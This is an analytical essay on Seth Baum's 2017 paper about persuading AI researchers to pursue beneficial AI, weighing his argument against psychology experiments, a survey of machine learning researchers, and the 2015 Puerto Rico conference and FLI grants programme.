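# Seth Baum's 2017 paper on persuading AI researchers to build beneficial AI

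## What Baum argued about rules and researchers' own motives

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum asks how to get artificial intelligence (AI) researchers to choose designs that are good for society. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper online in September 2016 and in print in November 2017. Baum compares imposing rules and rewards on researchers from outside with changing what they want to build. Most earlier writing dealt with rules and rewards. Baum argues that researchers' own motives matter at least as much, partly because whether a rule works can depend on them. He calls AI designed to be safe and good for society "beneficial AI". He uses the term both for near-term systems, such as self-driving cars, and for possible superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent and capable than people.

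Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he co-founded in 2011. The think tank studies threats to civilisation, including nuclear war, climate change and AI. According to Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he studied optics and electrical engineering before completing a doctorate in geography, with a dissertation on climate change assessment. The paper reflects that background, taking many of its examples from environmental protection because so little research existed on promoting beneficial AI. In 2016, GCRI's main AI project was a set of risk models for superintelligence. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), lists a recommended grant of $100,000 for that project. FLI, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, also funded part of the work on Baum's paper.

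Baum wrote that the AI field in 2016 was working mainly on more capable systems, "with little regard to social impacts". Others had made similar complaints. Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, granted that signing an open letter calling for beneficial AI might seem odd, since hardly anyone would want the opposite, and gave the field's traditional focus as the reason for signing. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), thought that progress had made it timely to work on AI's benefits to society as well as its capability. The evidence for the complaint was fairly weak. GCRI repeated it to the White House in its *RFI Response* (2022), citing Baum's own paper and a short magazine interview, neither of which is a survey of researchers. GCRI did add the concrete example that machine learning researchers often built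 larger models to gain accuracy without regard for their energy use.

Baum separates the technical problem of finding safe and beneficial AI designs from the social problem of getting developers to use them, which is the subject of the paper. Solving the technical problem does little good if developers don't use the resulting designs.

### Constraints, incentives and wants

Baum calls constraints and incentives extrinsic measures when outsiders impose them on AI researchers so that they pursue beneficial AI even if they do not want to. Constraints require or forbid certain designs. Kumar gives an example from the GCRI project in which governments might require anyone developing superintelligence to build in safety measures. Incentives leave the choice open but reward some options or penalize others. A funding agency might pay more for safer designs, or a court might make a company pay for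 the harm its system does. Baum warns in a note that incentives can also provoke a backlash. American environmentalists proposed pollution taxes partly to suit industries that disliked constraints, but the industries largely avoided the taxes as well.

An intrinsic measure encourages researchers to want to pursue beneficial AI. Baum found one notable call for such a measure in the earlier literature. In 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told John Bohannon of *Science* that the field should change "how practitioners define what they do". Researchers who see safety as part of building an AI system would consider it bad work to neglect safety, even if no one checked. Baum classed the measures discussed in *Research Priorities*, which Russell wrote with Dewey and Tegmark, as mostly extrinsic, so Russell had argued for both kinds within about a year.

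The line between extrinsic and intrinsic measures is less clear than the definitions suggest. Baum lists stigma against harmful AI among the measures that work on researchers' wants, yet in a note he classes social sanctions as extrinsic, as an incentive that uses a social penalty, and adds that they can also cultivate norms. Both can be true, because a researcher whose colleagues disapprove of careless work may take more care only to avoid their disapproval, or may come to share their view. Only a researcher who shares it will keep taking care when nobody is watching. A measure is therefore intrinsic if it changes what the researcher wants, and an observer often cannot tell from the measure alone whether it will.

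### Why the reaction to a rule matters

Baum argues that most outside measures, such as a government requirement for safe designs, generally presume that developers would not choose those designs on their own. The government therefore has to find out who is complying and punish those who are not. Baum notes that rewards are easier to administer, because groups that qualify for a reward will tend to come forward, while groups that deserve a penalty will hide. But compliance also depends on what the people under the rule think of it. If they approve, most of them will comply with little enforcement. If they resent it, they will comply less, and in the worst case the outcome will be worse than with no measure at all. Baum therefore concludes that anyone who designs rules for AI has to study the social psychology of the researchers who will live under them.

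He gives an example of each outcome. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, even though the authorities rarely enforce them. Some people believe that a US constitutional amendment against flag burning might lead to more of it, because burning a flag would become a protest against government repression of free speech.

Neither example transfers easily to AI. Dog owners walk their dogs in front of neighbours, whose disapproval is a social penalty. Baum classifies such penalties as extrinsic measures, so the law may owe part of its success to one. Choices made inside a research laboratory have far fewer witnesses. The flag example is a prediction about an amendment that the United States has never adopted, and Baum presents it only as something people sometimes believe. It also depends on flag burning being an act of expression, which gains meaning when the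 state forbids it. Few researchers would probably build an unsafe system as a protest, though some might well stop volunteering for safety work if it became a matter of paperwork. The examples show that people's reactions can determine whether a rule works, but experiments and field evidence are needed to establish how often this happens and whether it happens among AI researchers.

Baum gives a further reason to care about motives in his note on catastrophic AI. Penalties for finished products deter because makers expect to pay for the damage. If an AI could cause a catastrophe, there might be no penalty large enough to compensate for the damage, and in the extreme case nobody would be left alive to impose one. This argument applies to incentives on completed technologies. Grants, inspections and prohibitions could still be used during development, but they require outsiders to judge a system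 before it has done anything wrong, when the researchers themselves are usually best placed to see a danger. Whether they report it depends a good deal on their motives.

### An illustration with 100 research groups

The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not Baum's. Suppose that there are 100 research groups and that 50 of them choose safe designs unprompted. A government then makes safe designs compulsory, but it can check so little that only one in five of the unwilling groups complies. Write *w* for the number of groups that are willing once the rule is in force. The number of groups with safe designs is then

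*w* + 0.2 × (100 − *w*) = 20 + 0.8*w*.

| How researchers take the rule | Willing groups | Unwilling groups that comply | Groups with safe designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They welcome it | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Their attitudes do not change | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| They resent it | 20 | 16 | 36 |

Without the rule, 50 groups have safe designs. With the rule and no change in attitudes, 60 do. If resentment cuts the number of willing groups to 20, the total is 36, which is worse than having no rule. The rule backfires whenever 20 + 0.8*w* is less than 50, where *w* is the number of willing groups, so it backfires when *w* is below 37.5. The rule still helps slightly if resentment costs the government 12 of its 50 willing groups, but it backfires if the loss reaches 13.

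That margin depends heavily on enforcement. If a share *p* of the unwilling groups complies, the rule backfires when *w* is below (50 − 100*p*) / (1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.4, the threshold drops to about 17 groups. With *p* at 0.5, the rule cannot backfire, because half the groups would comply even if all of them were unwilling. Persuasion also adds less as enforcement improves. Persuading one more group adds 0.8 of a safe design on average when one in five of the unwilling complies, but only 0.1 when nine in ten do. So Baum's claim that motives matter at least as much as rules is plausible where a government can see little of what researchers do, but much less plausible where it can see nearly everything.

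The model leaves out at least two important factors, which have opposite implications. Resentment may also make unwilling groups better at evasion, which would lower *p* and make the outcome worse than the table suggests. The model also counts every group equally, which is reasonable for self-driving cars but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe by itself. In that case, the danger comes entirely from the 16 groups that still hold out under a welcome rule. Persuasion seldom reaches everyone, and a strictly enforced constraint is hardest to replace for the last holdouts.

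### Whether Baum opposed regulation

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) read the paper as making a stronger claim than this. Their *AGI Safety Literature Review* surveys work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. They describe Baum as wary of regulation because it may backfire by making researchers look for ways around it. They also report that he considers intrinsic measures "more likely to be effective" and recommends either intrinsic measures alone or a combination of the two kinds.

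Baum claims less in the abstract, where he writes that intrinsic measures are "at least as important" as extrinsic ones and that intrinsic factors can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed. The first statement is compatible with a preference for intrinsic measures but does not express one. The second suggests he thinks rules can work. In his non-technical summary, he calls intrinsic measures powerful, again without ranking them above rules, and asks designers of extrinsic measures to consider how researchers will react so that the measures can succeed.

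Everitt and colleagues also conflate rules that merely fail with rules that backfire. In the illustration, if every unwilling group finds a way around the rule and nobody's attitude changes, 50 groups have safe designs, the same number as before. The rule has failed and the resources spent on it are wasted, but it has not backfired in Baum's sense, which requires putting off people who would otherwise have done the right thing.

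Later work from Baum and his institute, GCRI, fits the milder reading. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum wanted more researchers to see benefiting society as the purpose of their work, and he recommended technical research and public policy alongside this change in norms. In 2022 GCRI urged the White House to support certification of AI systems, which can be voluntary or mandatory, and in the same document asked for computer scientists who better understand the ethical and social side of their work. This evidence suggests that Baum was wary of badly received regulation, and that Everitt and colleagues went further than his own summary of the argument when they reported that he thought intrinsic measures more effective.

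### When employers overrule researchers

All of this assumes that researchers choose the designs, but in a company they may only propose them. Managers decide what to release, under pressure from investors and competitors. A laboratory full of people who want beneficial AI can still release the riskier product if the safer one would take six months longer. In that case, changing the researchers' motives would have little effect.

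Two of the suggestions that Everitt and colleagues attribute to Baum partly answer this objection. The first is to stop describing AGI development as a winner-takes-all race and to stress that a hurried race is likely to end in a very unsafe AGI. A company that believes this has a selfish reason to slow down, because an unsafe AGI would harm the winner too. This reasoning does not cover harms to other people. GCRI cites social media companies whose recommendation systems promote extremist content because it keeps users engaged, and such a company profits from the harm even if everyone describes it accurately. The second suggestion is to enlist organisations that want safe AI for their own purposes and whose funding researchers want, such as car manufacturers and the military. Competition then favours safety, at least where the buyer suffers when the product fails. But this funding is an incentive,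 so the second suggestion relies on an extrinsic measure.

By 2022 GCRI was treating the problem as one of collective action, in which each party follows its own interest and all of them end up worse off. It recommended partnerships between governments and companies, at home and across borders, including with rival powers such as China where appropriate. The collective action view is hard to reconcile with the first step of Baum's argument, that rules would be unnecessary if developers wanted beneficial designs. A company may want a safe design but be unable to afford it unless its competitors have to adopt one too, so it needs the rule and would probably welcome it. This objection weakens Baum's account of why rules exist. It also gives some support to his view that how developers receive rules matters, because a rule that protects willing developers from being undercut has supporters inside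 the industry from the start.

Employers' power to overrule their researchers also depends on how easily they can replace them. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the community's success in pressuring employers and governments to a shared culture and to strong demand for scarce talent. The persuasion Baum had in mind could strengthen that culture but could not affect the supply of talent. If qualified people became plentiful, researchers with good motives would have much less power to act on them.

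## Experiments on norms, messages and commitments

Baum suggested several ways to change what AI researchers want. Advocates of beneficial AI could cultivate social norms in research communities, send messages through people researchers respect, frame those messages so that beneficial AI sounds appealing, and stigmatise AI that harms society. They could also form alliances with car makers and the military, ask researchers to endorse safe AI in public, and remind them when they fall short of that commitment. Most of his evidence comes from research in other fields. Psychologists have since repeated or reanalysed much of that research, and some of it has held up far better than the rest.

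### Norms, and how they can pull careful people down

A social norm is a shared sense in a group of what members usually do (a descriptive norm) or ought to do (an injunctive norm). Baum argued in 2018 that establishing a norm will often achieve more than persuading researchers one at a time. He would start with near-term matters such as discrimination or the safety of medical AI, because researchers already accept that these are real. He expected the norm to still apply when more advanced systems arrived, and he thought some researchers who began to reflect on ethics would come to care about future generations too. His evidence that norms last comes mostly from historical examples, such as the norms against slavery and racism. Laws backed those norms for much of their history, so it is hard to tell from them what norms do alone.

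Baum also cites an experiment on electricity use that gives a reason for caution. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues left notices on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California. Each notice gave the household's recent consumption and the neighbourhood average. Half of the notices also had a face, smiling for households below the average and frowning for those above it. Without the face, heavy users cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but light users raised theirs by 0.89. With the face, heavy users cut theirs by 1.72, and light users raised theirs by only 0.24, too little to distinguish from no change.

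Some drift towards the average would have happened anyway, since a household with an unusually low reading one week tends to have a more ordinary one the next. But this drift would have been the same whether or not light users got a smiling face. The gap between 0.89 and 0.24 is therefore better evidence of a harmful effect than the rise of 0.89 alone.

Allcott's *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011) analysed randomised trials of a similar message, using letters that compared households' energy use with their neighbours'. The trials covered about 600,000 American households. Average consumption fell by about 2 percent. The heaviest tenth of users cut theirs by 6.3 percent and the lightest tenth by 0.3 percent, so light users did not respond by using more. The letters also praised low users, so the result fits what Schultz and colleagues found with the smiling face, but it does not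 show that giving the average alone is harmless.

Telling AI researchers how many of their colleagues neglect safety may entrench the neglect, because those who take more care than most would learn that the field expects less. Baum's complaint that the field works with little regard to social impacts may be a fair premise for a paper, but it would be a poor message to present at a conference. If the complaint is true and advocates have to say it, the electricity experiment suggests they should also express clear approval of the people who already take care.

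### Messengers, framing and stigma

Baum advised advocates to drop talk of a race with a winner, to address researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and to assure them that attention to safety does not threaten their jobs. No one appears to have tested these messages on AI researchers. The closest experiment, by the economist Abel Brodeur, measured how messages about AI and energy use affected consumers' attitudes. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. Attributing a message to a scientist rather than a journalist made very little difference, which Brodeur said was consistent with earlier evidence.

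This is weak evidence against the emphasis on messengers. To most consumers, an unnamed scientist and an unnamed journalist are both strangers. But an AI researcher can often judge whether a speaker knows the subject, and may have read the speaker's papers, so the messenger could matter much more inside the field than outside it.

There is more evidence that stigma has influenced AI researchers. Baum quotes the computer scientist Nils Nilsson on researchers who avoided work on advanced future AI for fear of "losing our respectability". No rule prohibited that work, but disapproval still steered people away from it, which supports Baum's view that stigma can shape what researchers choose to do. But the same disapproval presumably also discouraged people from studying the dangers of advanced AI, and a new stigma could likewise discourage useful research.

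Nuclear weapons are harder to stigmatize. Baum cites Borrie's 2014 article *Humanitarian Reframing of Nuclear Weapons and the Logic of a Ban*, about a campaign to focus discussion of the weapons on what they do to people. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The campaign persuaded states that had no nuclear weapons to give up. If a stigma on dangerous AI spread in the same way, it would reach the most committed developers last.

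### Allies who pay, and the effect of payment on interest

Car makers and armed forces would influence researchers largely through funding. Baum cites two lines of research relevant to whether such rewards do harm. One is about paying people for a task they find interesting, and the other is about merely reminding people of money.

Deci (1971), in *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, gave 24 students three sessions with a block puzzle that most people enjoy. In the second session, he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In every session, he left the students alone for eight minutes with the puzzle and some magazines, and timed how long they kept working on the puzzle. Between the first and third sessions, the paid students' time fell by about 50 seconds, while the unpaid students' time rose by about 28. With 12 students in each group, the difference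 was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In a further experiment, Deci found that praise did not have this effect.

This apparent weakening of interest, which economists call crowding out, led to a long dispute. Cameron and Pierce (1994), in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce interest. They found harm mainly where people expected a tangible reward for doing a task, regardless of how well they did it. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) objected that this analysis mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, where there is little interest to lose. In their review of 128 experiments, expected rewards tied to a task reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while praise increased it. Still, both sides thought that the conditions attached to a reward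 matter, and neither thought that praise does damage.

Deci measured what people did after payments had stopped, so for AI these results mainly raise a concern about temporary payments for safety work. A three-year grant programme might leave some researchers less interested in safety than before, whereas a funder that pays indefinitely may never see this effect. Paying researchers who have no interest in safety is probably pure gain, because they have no existing motivation to crowd out. An ordinary salary is also unlikely to do much harm, because it does not depend on choosing a safe design.

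The research on reminders of money has held up less well. Vohs, Mead and Goode (2006), in *The Psychological Consequences of Money*, reported nine experiments in which small reminders of money made people more self-reliant and less helpful. In one, students unscrambled phrases and could then donate from two dollars in coins. Those whose phrases included some about money gave 77 cents on average, and the others gave $1.34. If that effect were reliable, even talking about incentives might make researchers less inclined to think of society.

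The 2006 money-priming result does not look reliable. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated a related experiment, in which a faint picture of money had increased people's support for the existing social system. They used 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants in total and found essentially no effect. Lodder and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Money Priming*, pooled 246 experiments and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but also strong signs of publication bias, with successes published and failures left out. Psychologists have not abandoned the wider idea that cues affect behaviour. Dai (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found a moderate average effect across many kinds of cue, which remained after adjusting for publication bias. But that average is weak evidence about money in particular,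 and Baum's argument is better without the 2006 result. Advocates lose little by dropping it, since people who negotiate large pay packages already have money in mind.

### Public commitments and reminders

Baum's most specific technique is what psychologists call induced hypocrisy, in which advocates get researchers to say publicly that they care about safe AI and later point out where they have not acted that way. The mismatch should cause cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, which researchers may resolve by coming to believe that they do want safe AI.

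Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, tried the method on 80 women on their way from a campus swimming pool to the showers. They asked one group to sign a poster urging others to take shorter showers, and a second to answer questions that reminded them of their own wasteful showers. A third group did both and a fourth did neither. An observer then discreetly timed the showers. The averages, in seconds, were as follows.

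| | No questions about own showers | Questions about own showers |
|---|---|---|
| Did not sign the poster | 302 | 248 |
| Signed the poster | 248 | 221 |

The women who did both took showers 81 seconds shorter than those who did neither, a reduction of more than a quarter. Those who did only one, whichever it was, took showers about 54 seconds shorter. If hypocrisy explained the reduction, one would expect either step alone to have little effect, and both together to have more than the sum of their separate effects, which was about 108 seconds. With only 20 women in each group, the averages are too uncertain to be conclusive, but they fit a simpler explanation, that anything drawing attention to water use shortens showers.

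*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019), a later review, combined 38 studies, nine unpublished, and found that the method increased both people's intentions and their behaviour. Too few of the studies had measured discomfort to show whether it caused the effect. The review also found signs that reminding people of their lapses can be enough without the public commitment. If so, the public pledge, which would be awkward to get from AI researchers, may be the less useful part of the technique.

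Asking people what they intend to do also has a small effect on their behaviour. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behavior* pools 116 tests and reports an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations and little support for cognitive dissonance as the explanation.

The largest recent test of dissonance, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), used a different procedure. Its 4,898 participants, in 39 laboratories, wrote short essays. Some argued against their own opinion after a reminder that they were free to refuse, others did so under plain instruction, and a third group wrote on a neutral topic. According to the theory, people who chose to write against their own view should shift towards what they wrote, because they cannot blame the instruction. The 1983 experiment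 that the design was based on had found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations, with ten people per group. In the new study, freedom to refuse made no significant difference. Participants who argued against their own view did shift compared with those who wrote on a neutral topic, so writing the arguments apparently had some influence, whatever the reason. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries, Sleegers (2024) defended the team's doubts about the procedure and criticised dissonance research more widely for small samples and a lack of open data and methods.

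This failure matters mainly for researchers who are indifferent to safety, not for those who already care about it but neglect it in practice. Induced hypocrisy asks people to endorse something they already believe. Baum, however, hoped that commitments might lead researchers to *believe* that they want safe AI, which is a change of attitude. The shower experiment measured how long women washed, and most of them presumably already approved of saving water. The essay experiments are a closer comparison for researchers who do not yet hold the belief, and the main prediction failed there. Public commitments therefore probably help people act on a motive they have, but there is much less reason to think they create one.

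Baum's techniques may also interfere with each other. Vaidis and colleagues note earlier findings that people change their attitudes less under dissonance after a boost to their self-worth. Those findings come from the same small-sample literature, so they deserve some suspicion. But if they are right, assuring researchers that they are good people would weaken the discomfort that makes reminders of their lapses effective, and an advocate would have to choose between the two techniques for a given audience.

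### Tests on AI researchers themselves

The closest direct test of messages came six years after Baum's paper appeared online. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) recruited authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences and asked them to read or watch introductions to AI safety. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Only 28 people rated most of the materials, and 29 or 30 rated some.

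Participants most liked a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, also a machine learning researcher. They tended to dislike an essay by Ajeya Cotra and, even more, a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, though the organisers admired both. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for work written by AI researchers, and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

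This result seems to support Baum's point about respected messengers, but the design cannot separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. Steinhardt is an insider, but his posts also barely mention the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Commenters pointed out that readers may have preferred the text that required them to accept the least. One proposed isolating the effect of status by keeping the texts the same and swapping the authors' names. Gates thought status probably mattered but doubted that the team would have the money, time and access to researchers for that test. Participants also knew that Gates, who had made one of the talks, was running the survey and paying them, though Gates reported that they seemed quite willing to criticise.

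The ratings are also imprecise. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, an average from 28 people would have a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points. That is small enough to tell a favourite from a text that most people disliked, but not to rank adjacent texts on the list.

Researchers can like a text without acting on it. A commenter guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that a field exists for making AI systems do what their designers intend. Another replied that uncontroversial material might prepare people for stronger arguments a year later. Baum had nearly the same hope when he recommended starting with near-term issues. The survey has no follow-up that could show which commenter was right. Some commenters also worried about choosing arguments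 because they persuade rather than because they are true. This is a practical concern as well as an ethical one, since researchers who noticed this would have good reason to distrust the next message.

Gates's interviews come closer to measuring change. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke with 97 researchers, 92 of them drawn from submissions to two major conferences, about the risks of advanced AI. Five to six months later, 51 percent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent, or roughly 14 people, said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are encouraging for a single conversation, but the interviewees had agreed to talk about the subject, they reported their own changes to the project that had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. "Something new" could mean anything from reading a paper to changing a research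 programme.

Of 55 interviewees who discussed whether they might work on making advanced AI follow its designers' intentions, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or incentives. An outside measure such as a grant would help them act on their interest. Many interviewees also assumed that governments, companies or other researchers already had the problem under control, which complicates the lesson from the electricity bills. Telling researchers that most colleagues neglect safety may make neglect seem normal, but telling them that many colleagues are working on it may encourage them to leave it to those colleagues. Households don't have the same reason to leave saving to others, because a neighbour's saving does not lower their own bill.

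### From showers to competing firms

A swimmer can turn off her shower on her own within seconds of deciding to, and she loses nothing by doing so. An engineer who wants a safer system may need months of work and the agreement of a team and a manager. A small change in motivation is much less likely to last through that many steps. The engineer can also say, often truthfully, that the employer decides what to release, an excuse the swimmer lacks. Vaidis and colleagues list denying responsibility among the ways people relieve dissonance.

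Comparison with peers is also harder to arrange among AI researchers. A meter gives each household an exact figure, and its neighbours are a natural group to compare it with, but there is no similar measure of care in AI design. Researchers at a leading firm may compare themselves with their colleagues more than with the field as a whole, in which case a norm among academics might not reach them. But researchers in a small specialism know one another's work and depend on one another's good opinion, perhaps more than neighbours do, so approval and disapproval could have a stronger effect on them than on the households in San Marcos.

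In the earlier illustration with 100 research groups, a weakly enforced rule that left attitudes unchanged produced 60 groups with safe designs. For a rough estimate of what persuasion could add, suppose it won over 15 percent of the 50 unwilling groups, the share of Gates's interviewees who reported doing something new at work. The total would rise to 66. This estimate is generous, since choosing a safe design is far more demanding than most new actions at work, and a group is harder to persuade than a person. The gain would still be worthwhile if persuasion took few resources, but stricter enforcement that raised compliance among unwilling groups from 20 to 40 percent would bring the total to 70.

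The techniques should transfer best to actions that researchers control and colleagues can see, such as reporting a fault, running an extra test or discussing possible harms in a paper. A visible norm of approval or a reminder of a past promise could influence a researcher's decision to do these things. None of these experiments tested persuasion on the managers who decide what to release.

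## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference and open letter as a test case

According to Everitt and colleagues, Baum's ways of building norms include meetings and larger groups of researchers who openly promote safe AI. FLI organised a prominent meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, where about 80 researchers, executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers discussed the future of AI. The meeting led to an open letter and then a $10 million grants programme. FLI partly funded Baum's paper, and Baum states in it that the views are his own and not necessarily FLI's.

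### Who came and what they discussed

*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), lists eleven scientific organisers, including Stuart Russell, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both Skype and FLI, helped to pay for the event. The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants could not share anyone's remarks without permission. FLI said that privacy would make the discussion more candid. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the organisers did not make the conference public until it was over. Researchers who feared for their respectability could try out an opinion at a private meeting with little risk.

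The conference had four main sessions of three hours each. One was about keeping the economic benefits of AI while limiting the damage to the labour market. Another was about how and when people might create human-level AI. A third covered the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass people. The last was on law and ethics, including who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone, even if such cars save many lives overall. The speakers on the intelligence explosion included Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. The sessions on the economy and on law and ethics, half of the four, also covered issues relevant to researchers who thought superintelligence was science fiction.

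Galef (2015) announced the letter for FLI on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Its signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and recommended more research on making it "robust and beneficial". The accompanying *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* proposed work in economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science. Its technical goals were better ways to prove that a system meets its specification, check that the specification is what people want, protect the system from attackers and keep it under human control once it is running. The signatories did not promise to change their own work, and the letter does not mention human extinction or slowing down.

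Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time *AI Magazine* printed it, and the total later passed 11,000. So few people attended the San Juan conference that its discussions cannot have persuaded most of the signatories directly. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning, all signed, but none appears in FLI's photograph of the participants.

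### From Musk's donation to 37 grants

Musk announced a $10 million donation at the end of the conference, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). FLI made the donation public on 15 January. Musk's stated reason, quoted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), was that leading researchers were saying AI safety was important and he agreed with them.

The Future of Life Institute (2015) received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July it announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams, or roughly one applicant in eight. The average award was about $190,000 for up to three years' work. Musk's donation covered $6 million of the total, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose staff had followed the selection closely, added $1,186,000. Some of the winners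 were already prominent in the field. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar 2015) quotes one of them, Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose project was about getting learning systems to notice when they face a situation they cannot handle.

In Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the staff praised the proposals and the review panel but had some complaints. FLI had capped overheads at 15 percent and told finalists that small budgets had a much better chance, and some leading institutions withdrew proposals that the staff considered strong. The staff thought this budget pressure might partly explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the approach behind most recent progress in AI. If so, the researchers whose designs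 would soon matter most got the least help from the programme. The staff also saw some risk that attention to AI safety would lead to counterproductive regulation, though on balance they expected grants like this one to make that less likely.

FLI gave a further $2 million to ten projects in 2018. By then, the first round had supported more than 40 papers, according to FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018). That is a little over one paper per team.

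### Persuaded there, or convinced already

Participants in San Juan saw respected colleagues take the subject seriously. Nate Soares directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he recalled expecting people at the conference to dispute that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but said that a consensus quickly formed instead. Conn wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end.

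Conn and Soares both had reasons to present the conference as a success. Conn was writing for its organiser, and Soares published his account the day before MIRI opened a fundraiser. Neither reported any measurement of participants' earlier views, and the guest list suggests that many needed little persuading. Going by the photograph and biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), at least ten of the 80 or so participants worked at MIRI or at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Two of the organisers, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge welcomed Musk's donation, it mentioned that he was one of its advisers (CSER, 2015), so he was probably worried before he saw any signatures on the open letter.

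This is a good objection to the claim that the meeting changed minds, but a weaker one to the claim that it built a norm, because a descriptive norm depends on what people believe about their colleagues. If many researchers privately thought that safety mattered but assumed their peers would laugh at it, a meeting could correct that assumption without changing anyone's view of the risk, and the letter could do the same for people who had not been there. That would also explain how a consensus formed in under four days, which is very little time for experts to change their minds about their own subject. This remains a conjecture, since nobody seems to have asked the participants what they had expected of one another.

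The letter's mild wording made agreement easier to get, because a researcher who feared extinction and one who wanted more reliable software could both sign without discovering that they disagreed. The signatures are fairly strong evidence that safety research had become respectable to endorse in public, but readers can infer very little from them about how much danger the signatories saw.

The wording also made the letter a weak commitment. An advocate can remind people of their lapses only if they have fallen short of some standard, and could hardly accuse a signatory of failing to support "expanded research". Baum complained about the field's priorities more than a year and a half after the letter. If he was right, signing had not yet changed what most researchers did at work.

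The grants gave researchers what Baum would call an extrinsic incentive to take part. The 300 applications may reflect an interest that no funder had supported before. They may also include much existing work under a new description, and Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that other funders would have supported some of the winning projects. Still, $190,000 could pay for a doctoral student or junior researcher for a few years, and someone who starts a career on safety problems may well stay with them. This is probably the most plausible way the money could have changed what people wanted.

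### The Asilomar principles and new institutions

FLI held a sequel in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. Grant recipients discussed their progress at a two-day workshop, and then a wider group met for a conference (Conn 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). The event produced 23 principles for AI. One says that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, which is closer to a standard that someone could visibly break than anything in the 2015 letter. According to *Norms for Beneficial A.I* (2019), research leaders at DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed the principles, and California's legislature unanimously backed them in 2018.

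Belfield wrote that several thousand AI researchers had signed the principles. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* gives a lower count of 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, along with 3,923 other people. By that count, fewer than a third of the signatories worked in the field whose norms the principles were supposed to shape.

Belfield also called the Puerto Rico conference a landmark and listed research groups founded in the following years, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Partnership on AI, both in 2016. The dates are consistent with the conference having helped, but they are not evidence that it did. There is better evidence for a smaller, later project on governing new technology. Wendell Wallach, who had been in San Juan, told an audience at the Carnegie Council (2018) that this project had begun at the 2015 event.

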